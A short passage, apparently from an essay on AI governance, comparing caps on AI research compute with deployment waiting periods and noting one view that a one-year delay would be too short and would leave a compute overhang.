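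elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps to waiting periods but think that combining them would be best. A cap slows research immediately, while a rule against using new models has more effect over the long term.

Larsen and Dean expect that a one-year delay would be too short to prevent a disaster, and they want governments to use the time to negotiate a more durable agreement. Their cap would also leave a large overhang, because the chips would still be in the company's data centers, serving customers. If the cap ended, the company could return them to research much faster than anyone could build new ones.
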